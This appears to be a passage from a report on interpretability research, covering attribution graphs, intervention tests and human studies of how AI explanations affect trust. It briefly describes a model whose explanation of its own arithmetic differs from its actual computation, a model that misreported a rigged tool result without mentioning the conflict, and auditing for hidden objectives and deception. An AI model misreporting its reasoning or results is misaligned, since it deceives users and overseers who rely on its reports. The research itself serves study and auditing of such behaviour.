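A description in words is a claim about a model that researchers still have to check. They can also try to expose the mechanism. They look for features that are active between the question and the answer, trace how those features influence each other, then change one and see whether the output changes as expected. Šekrst and Geld call this the intervention standard. It keeps the explanation separate from the test, because researchers use the explanation to predict what a change will do, and the model's output can show that the prediction is wrong.

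### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output while a model processed one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

They start by replacing the model's MLPs, whose neurons are hard to interpret, with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output from a few active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream $x$ at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

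$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell$, JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. Training minimizes the error of this estimate plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token.

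Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy predictions.

The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt. They record the transcoder's errors at every token and layer and add them back as error nodes. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and normalization factors and hold them fixed. The result, a local replacement model, has exactly the same output as the original. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the outputs match only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the match is also no evidence that the features are right, since the error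 nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses.

Once these parts are fixed, the direct effects of features on one another are linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight, and the target's total input is the sum of its edges:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature (activation 4 × weight 0.5), a feature for state capitals (3 × 0.4) and an error node (0.8). The total is 2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4. The graph predicts that changing the Texas feature's activation from 4 to −4 would reduce the total to 0. The graph can't explain where the 0.8 comes from, because error nodes have no inputs.

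An attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the parts that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behavior explained by 20 percent. They then label the remaining features, mostly by hand, and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". The graph therefore depends on words too, and its labels can be wrong in the same ways as other feature labels.

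At this stage, the graph describes the local replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test this hypothesis by changing the features in the original model.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Haiku 3.5. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorized the answer from a similar sentence.

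The graph suggests that the model reaches "Austin" in two ways. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Some features for Dallas also promote "Austin" directly.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step path by suppressing one group of features at a time, after they had fixed the labels and groups. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce something other than a capital.

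They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap and the suppression tests together are good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. After the swap, the model named California's capital, as the graph predicted, rather than just writing about California. The suppression tests changed some groups of features and left others alone. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the output, because some of the agreement among features comes from the way the researchers intervene.

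A model could write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" regardless of how it reached the answer. The sentence also omits the direct path from Dallas to Austin, which a reader would have no reason to suspect exists.

### Adding 36 and 59

A model's account and its computation differ more clearly in the addition example. In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In another path, which computes the last digit, a feature for adding 6 and 9 leads to one for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

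When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. Testing the model on more sums would probably not have exposed the difference, because both methods give the right answers.

The table shows some of the interventions from the Dallas and addition experiments.

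| Prompt | What the researchers changed | Original output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state containing Dallas | Suppressed Texas, activated California | Austin | Sacramento |
| 36 + 59 | Reversed the features for "ends in 6" | 95 | 98 |
| 36 + 59 | Reversed the features for "ends in 9" | 95 | 91 |
| The year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* | Replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" | 1995 | 1998 |

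The answer 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Disrupting the last digits left the model's estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. This result is more informative, because if the model were carrying the 1, its tens digit would depend on the sum of the last digits.

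The journal example shows that the same feature also works outside arithmetic problems. The year before *Polymer* first appeared ends in 9, so adding the volume number, 36, gives a year ending in 5. A label based on example texts could easily miss this addition, and Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented sums ending in 5.

### Using both on one wrong tool result

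A description can suggest where to look, and researchers can then check it with an attribution graph. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Opus 4.6 reported 491 even though a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had reused an answer it had worked out in advance.

The text alone did not show whether the early answer had any effect. The model could have represented 491 while reading the question and then calculated it again at the end, or it could have failed to process the tool's result at all. The graph makes both possibilities less likely. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output, and the model used it, though it relied more on the earlier "ends in 91" features.

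The features in this graph came from a sparse autoencoder, and their influence was estimated from gradients. A stricter test would suppress the "ends in 91" features and check whether the model outputs 492.

Neither method explains why the model didn't mention the conflict. An attribution graph explains why a model produced a particular token, so it can't explain a comment the model never wrote. The system prompt may have contributed, since it described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, though it also instructed the model to report results accurately.

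### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction, the objective NLAs are trained on, can't replace an intervention. They divide a description into an identifying clause, which picks out the activation, and a characterizing clause, which states what the activation does.

In one example, a description states that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the reconstructor needs only the first claim to estimate the activation vector, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new wording moves the estimated vector. An intervention could distinguish these versions, because only the original implies that altering the activation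 will change how the model delivers bad news.

A description can be true without explaining anything. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got there. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, both would get the same score. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is idealized. A real activation contains more than Texas, so the two phrases would probably lead to different estimates.

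Deleting true claims raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones did, which one could raise as an objection. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims are simply closer to the activation on average, which would also explain why related false claims mattered more than unrelated ones.

They seem right that a good reconstruction score can't prove a causal claim, though such claims may still often be true. In practice, missing causes may be a bigger problem than false ones, since Karvonen and colleagues rarely found a causal link stated in NLA descriptions.

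### What edited descriptions add

The strongest evidence against this argument is that the model's output changed when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of the planned rhyme and the reward. The descriptions therefore seem to have captured something about the model's reasons.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but draw a weaker conclusion from them. A new word makes the reconstructor produce a vector in a different region of activation space, and that vector carries the content of the edit. The model may therefore respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. On this reading, the state affects the model's choice, but it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition toward certain outputs. The edit would shift each of these in the same direction.

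The weaker reading fits the evidence better because the researchers measured only the answers in the reward experiment, whereas in the Dallas experiment they also suppressed features that were already active and checked which others changed. To narrow down the possibilities, a researcher could, for example, apply the same edit and ask the model which numbers the prompt rewards. The answer should change if the edit altered the model's representation of the instructions, but not if it only made the model favor odd numbers. It would be harder to distinguish a belief about the reward from a representation of the instructions.

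Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about evaluation awareness. The manipulations show that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would change in the same way, so the results don't confirm that the model believes it is being tested.

They also criticize the usual advice to treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. The advice works for ordinary behavior. But for hidden objectives and strategic deception, researchers know the truth only in models they have deliberately trained to behave this way, so the advice is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most to an auditor.

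Their own proposal uses the reconstructor to make interventions easier. A researcher would edit a characterizing clause and check whether the estimated activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, the researcher would add the difference between the two estimates to the target's activation and compare the model's behavior with what the clause predicts. NLA reports would also list claims about what a state does separately from the content that identifies it, and mark untested claims as hypotheses. This should work well for a claim with a definite prediction, such as that the model plans to end a line with a certain word, but a claim that the model "suspects" something predicts much less.

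### The costs of each approach

Descriptions in words are easy to read and can mention anything that language can express. But an NLA description usually compresses a single layer's activation into a few paragraphs, and no one can tell which part of the activation led to which statement. The description also rarely states how its ideas are connected.

An attribution graph shows these connections, but it takes much more work, and someone has to train the transcoder first. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can often see the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting the interventions. They got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from these successes. They consider a failure to find a problem very modest evidence that a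 model is safe, because their method could easily have missed it.

The graphs can't explain some computations because they keep attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the tokens after "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which seems to depend on its attention patterns. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features.

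### How much of the model a circuit captures

To measure what a graph covers, Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only complete paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. For one example prompt, they compared the cross-layer transcoder with a simpler kind whose features contribute to only one layer:

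| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but the cross-layer version does much better on complete paths, probably because its paths are shorter. If features explain 80 percent of the input at each step, they explain 64 percent of a two-step path and 41 percent of a four-step path.

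Shorter paths may also be less faithful. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested these transcoders on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, which matched the toy model's behavior but hid the intermediate steps. The usual penalties on active features can encourage this, presumably because one feature that contributes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features. The post also reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin could therefore be a real shortcut or a product of the transcoder. The step through Texas is better supported because the interventions provide evidence for it.

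Ameisen and colleagues had already found that the local replacement model becomes less reliable further from an intervention. One layer after a change, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction as the original model's (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The graphs still helped predict which features influence which others. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

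*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study of how models use memory, reports much closer agreement in outputs. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement chose the same next token 98.7 percent of the time, though on prompts for the study's own tasks rather than varied text. The paper concludes that poor transcoders can't be why it found no circuit for extracting information in this model. The agreement makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a replacement can choose the same tokens through different internal computations.

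Researchers can also test a circuit by removing the rest of the model. *MechRL* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if patching away everything else barely changes the model's prediction. Circuits simple enough to interpret can leave out a lot by a related measure of faithfulness, on which 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 means it does no better than a model with every feature set to its average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted in an earlier study scored only 0.21.

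Automation could reduce the work of finding circuits. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, with roughly 32,000 connections among them. *MechRL* uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that removes connections one at a time, rewarding it for keeping the circuit faithful. The resulting circuit shows which heads and layers matter and how they connect, but a researcher still has to work out what each one represents.

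## What makes an explanation useful to its reader

An attribution graph that takes a trained researcher an hour to read is useless to someone who has been refused a loan. One sentence about their debts could be much more useful, if it is true and they can act on it.

### Understandable and accurate

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates two requirements for explanations. An explanation is meaningful if its intended reader understands it. It has explanation accuracy if it correctly reflects how the system produced its output, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness. Neither depends on whether the output is right. If a bank's system refuses a loan by mistake, the bank can still explain accurately how the system reached that decision.

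On this definition, a text can be meaningful only to a particular reader. Phillips and colleagues point out that developers and end users want different things from an explanation, and that a person's needs change with experience. They also accept that a simple explanation may have to be less complete. For example, a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" leaves out why the forecasters issued it, but a longer text would slow people down.

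Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications to find out how people explain things to each other. He found that people's questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened instead of another. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?" and adds that answering such a question is often easier than giving all the causes, because the answer only has to explain the difference between the two cases. A user who asks why the currency at the Eiffel Tower is the euro may mean "rather than the franc", in which case the answer is that France replaced the franc. If they mean "rather than the pound", the answer is that the tower is in France.

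People also expect an explainer to select one or two causes, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. "Most applicants like you fail to repay" is a poor explanation unless the explainer also says why. Finally, Miller describes explanation as social because a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

The goals of being meaningful and being accurate are most likely to conflict when an explainer chooses which causes to include. Every useful explanation leaves some causes out, and Miller notes that people's biases influence which causes they include. A model that learned to explain from human text may also choose the causes that people find acceptable, which could be why GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender when it compared the two candidates for a nursing job.

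### One refusal, explained to three readers

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a language model and refuses one because the model treated a repaid student loan as a current debt. The table shows three invented explanations of the refusal.

| Reader | Explanation | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | "We refused your application because we counted your €9,000 student loan as a current debt. Without it, we would have approved the application." | Send proof of repayment and ask for a new decision |
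| A developer | "Deleting the line 'student loan (repaid 2024)' lowers the probability of refusal from 0.81 to 0.22. Moving 'repaid' to the start of the line lowers it to 0.25." | Change how the form presents repaid loans |
| An auditor | "The system refused 90 of 500 test applications that listed a repaid loan. With the loan removed, it refused 40 of them." | Estimate how many people the fault affects and make the bank review past refusals |

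The applicant's version gives one cause and explains why the bank refused instead of approving. It leaves out probabilities, which the applicant doesn't need. The auditor could do little with it, because it covers one case and the auditor has to know about the others.

All three texts depend on the same test, which is to change the line about the loan and run the model again. If the bank skipped this test and asked the model to write the applicant's letter, the letter might read just as well, but it would be the model's unchecked explanation of itself.

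### What the law asks for

European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

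The company instead has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court suggested it could be enough to state how much the result would have changed if the data had been different, which is a contrastive explanation like the one in the applicant's letter. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

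Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in decisions that significantly affect them. Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026 under the Act's general timetable, but its practical effect also depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which apply from separate dates.

The words "actually applied" in the judgment mean that the explanation has to be accurate as well as readable. Accuracy is the harder requirement to meet for a language model, and neither the judgment nor Article 86 specifies how to check an explanation against the model's computation.

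### Four things that studies measure

Phillips and colleagues list several ways to measure whether an explanation is meaningful, including ratings, tests of whether people can predict what the system will do, and people's speed and accuracy on a task. An explanation can do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, a loan officer might rate the explanations highly but be unable to predict what the system will do with the next application, or might predict the system perfectly and still make bad loans.

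Deciding correctly is also different from relying on the system only when it is right. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, an officer who accepts every recommendation makes good decisions on average but catches none of its mistakes. Let $q$ be the share of questions the system gets right, $p_R$ the reader's accuracy on those questions, and $p_W$ the reader's accuracy on the rest. Then

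$$\text{reader's accuracy}=q\,p_R+(1-q)\,p_W$$

An explanation that makes readers more likely to agree with the model, whether it is right or wrong, raises $p_R$ and lowers $p_W$. Its effect on their overall accuracy depends on $q$, so a study that reports only overall accuracy can miss a large increase in the number of mistakes they accept.

### Predicting the model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about two models. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census-style records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

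Of the five kinds of explanation, LIME lists the most influential words or attributes with their weights, and Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same prediction. The Prototype method shows a similar known example, the Decision Boundary method shows small edits that would flip the prediction, and Composite combines these four. None of the five was free text written by a language model.

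In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers balanced the items so that a student who always guessed the true answer would match the model's output only half the time.

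Only two results were clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income records by about 11 percentage points, and Prototype raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by about 10. On the movie reviews, changes ranged from −2 to +4 points, with margins of error of around 10 points or more. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, with the same data grouped in two ways, so the clear results also need some caution.

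In one failure, the explanations did not tell students what would make a positive rating negative. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as a condition that was enough for that rating. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words, so Anchor's rule no longer applied and students could not use it to predict the new rating. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

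The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". On the income records, Composite had the second-highest average rating, 5.1, but improved predictions by only 0.3 points. Across all methods, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. There may be a weak connection, but these results give developers little reason to expect better predictions from choosing highly rated explanations.

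The forward test may have underestimated how useful the explanations were, because students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some had trouble remembering what they had learned. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a later design that alternates training and testing to reduce this problem. More recent results, such as Hong and Roth's with self-explanations, are more favorable.

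### Deciding with a model's help

In Hase and Bansal's study, people could be correct by predicting a model's mistake, but someone making a decision needs the right answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) looked at earlier studies in which explanations had made people's decisions more accurate. (Hase's coauthor was Mohit Bansal.) In the studies it tabulated, the AI alone was more accurate than people with the AI's help. For example, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy by themselves and 75 percent with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone reached 87 percent. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to agree with an AI that was more accurate than they were.

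Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, with about 100 per condition in the final data. In two tasks, people judged whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. The third task used questions from a law school admission test. One of the researchers wrote explanations of at most two sentences for these questions, based on a test preparation book. When the AI's answer was wrong, the researcher wrote an argument for that answer.

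Working with the AI improved people's accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82 percent, the AI alone scored 84 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89 percent. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88 percent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

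The book reviews were an exception. Explanations there raised accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help. An explanation may help a reader reject a wrong answer mainly when the reader already knows enough to do so.

People nevertheless liked the explanations. On the law school questions, 63 percent of those who saw one version of the written explanations called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

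### When a wrong answer comes with a good argument

A language model can write a fluent argument for a false answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each checked 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, such as the true claim "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons". Each of the five conditions had 16 people. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those passages.

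Explanations and passages looked equally good on average, with 74 and 73 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for people who saw only the claim. The explanations were also much quicker to read, at one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The difference appears when the results are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
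|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed a difference. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

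Putting these figures into the formula above gives a rough estimate that explanations lead to higher accuracy than passages when $0.87q+0.35(1-q)$ is greater than $0.79q+0.54(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above about 0.70. ChatGPT was right on 78 percent of the claims, so explanations led to slightly higher accuracy. However, people who read them were right 74 percent of the time, a little less often than if they had accepted every verdict.

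Current models would get more of these claims right. At $q=0.95$, the same rates would give 84 percent accuracy with explanations and 78 percent with passages, while someone who accepted every verdict would score 95 percent. The rates would probably change, since people tend to check less when a system is rarely wrong. But if accuracy on the remaining errors stayed near 35 percent, readers given explanations would still miss about two-thirds of them.

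Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 US adults and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the explanations and chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot.

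| What came with Theta's answer | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Accuracy on the wrong answers is low in every row because the questions were picked for being misleading, so the differences between rows are more informative than the absolute numbers. Explanations again made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

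Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. When responses included an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Readers couldn't tell a good justification from a bad one, at least on questions this hard, which is a strong reason not to substitute ratings for the other outcomes.

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" in its everyday sense, to mean details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. The study therefore doesn't test whether faithful explanations would work better. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer might reveal that the model guessed or followed a misleading hint, which should make readers more cautious. But the model might equally have reached the answer through a bad argument, and a faithful explanation that repeated the argument wouldn't protect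 readers from being misled by it.

### What helps readers and what misleads them

Miller's work seems to favor explanations that discuss an alternative. Si and colleagues tested something slightly different by asking ChatGPT to argue for and against each claim and showing people both arguments. Compared with showing a single explanation, this raised people's accuracy from 35 to 56 percent when that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent when it was right. On those figures, showing both arguments improves overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60 percent of the time.

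One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins. ChatGPT's argument against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but its argument for the claim repeated that he ranks third, which misled some readers. The most common reason readers wrote for their decisions, at 42 percent, was that one side seemed stronger. A contrastive explanation in Miller's sense would identify the fact on which the two answers differ, here Torre's rank, so that the reader could look it up.

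Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the second-best answer only when the AI had low confidence. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they were no more accurate overall. Doubting the AI's answer doesn't help people much if they can't work out the right one themselves.

Participants were most accurate on Theta's wrong answers when the answers included links to sources, even though they clicked on the links in only 22 to 28 percent of cases. In their written comments, 45 participants reported overruling Theta when a source contradicted it. Others trusted an answer more simply because it had sources. The links in this experiment came from the search engine Perplexity and were real and relevant. A product that attaches impressive links to unsupported statements could increase users' trust without helping them catch errors.

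Giving people sources along with an explanation also seems better than giving them the explanation alone. In both experiments, accuracy on wrong answers was 6 to 8 points higher when sources were added, and accuracy on right answers was no lower. The difference was not statistically significant in the smaller experiment, where people who saw only the sources were more accurate on wrong answers than every other group except those who saw both arguments.

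**Stated uncertainty.** In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the confidence score was as useful as any explanation, and it takes a second to read. For the reviews, the researchers had to correct the scores before showing them, because the model's raw confidence predicted its accuracy poorly. The same problem occurs when a model states its own confidence, as the activation oracles did when they rated their answers.

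*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared a model's accuracy with people's confidence in its answers. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated how often it was right. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

**Length.** Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra length did not make the answer more accurate. This fits older research, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that models explain at length by default because developers train them on human preferences, which would mean that this training encourages unwarranted trust.

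**Fluency.** Readers who can't judge an explanation's content may go by how well it reads. The clearest evidence comes from the fact-checking experiment, where self-contradiction was the most common reason people correctly rejected a wrong explanation (41 percent of cases). One explanation described a claim about a judge's death and burial as false, then gave details that confirmed it.

Kim and colleagues found the same with Theta. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64 percent for skin and 83 for lungs. People relied on these wrong answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so the three questions may differ from the others in other ways. They recommend pointing out inconsistencies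 to users. As models get better at writing consistent text, readers will probably lose one of the few warning signs they use.

**Further questions.** Phillips and colleagues describe explanation as a two-way conversation in which the system can also ask the user for clarification. In 2021 they knew of no system that could do this, but chatbots now can. Explanations seem to make people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing else, participants wanted to ask one 65 percent of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 28 percent, almost the same as for right answers.

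Participants could only write down their question, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking it would have helped. In a preliminary study, 16 people held real conversations with ChatGPT, and some trusted it less because they noticed that it changed its answers. Follow-up questions may therefore be most useful for checking whether a model's answers are consistent.

### Readers of activation descriptions

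All of these experiments concern answers that a person can look up, which isn't possible for a question such as whether a model privately suspects that it is in a test. Anthropic presented natural language autoencoders as a method that "does speak for itself", unlike earlier tools whose output trained researchers have to interpret. But its announcement reports no test on human readers. Its auditing experiment measured what an AI agent could do with the descriptions, and an agent may be more or less easily misled than a person.

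Šekrst and Geld worry about readers outside the field. They cite news coverage that described the method as revealing a model's actual thoughts, and expect a regulator who has read this to treat a description as testimony. The regulator might also take the absence of suspicious descriptions as proof of innocence. Šekrst and Geld give no data on how people actually react, but the experiments with ChatGPT's explanations make their argument plausible.

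NLA descriptions have several features that misled readers in those experiments. They are fluent, run to several paragraphs, include specific names and quotations, and give no indication of confidence. Anthropic advises reading for themes instead of relying on single claims, but following that advice means disregarding the most vivid parts of the text.

An experiment could use models in which researchers have planted secrets, so that the correct answers are known. One group of human auditors would get only the transcripts, a second would also get NLA descriptions, and a third would get the transcripts with descriptions from a different model. If the descriptions help, the second group should find more of the planted secrets than the first. The third group's results would show how often a fluent text leads people to report a secret that the model doesn't have.
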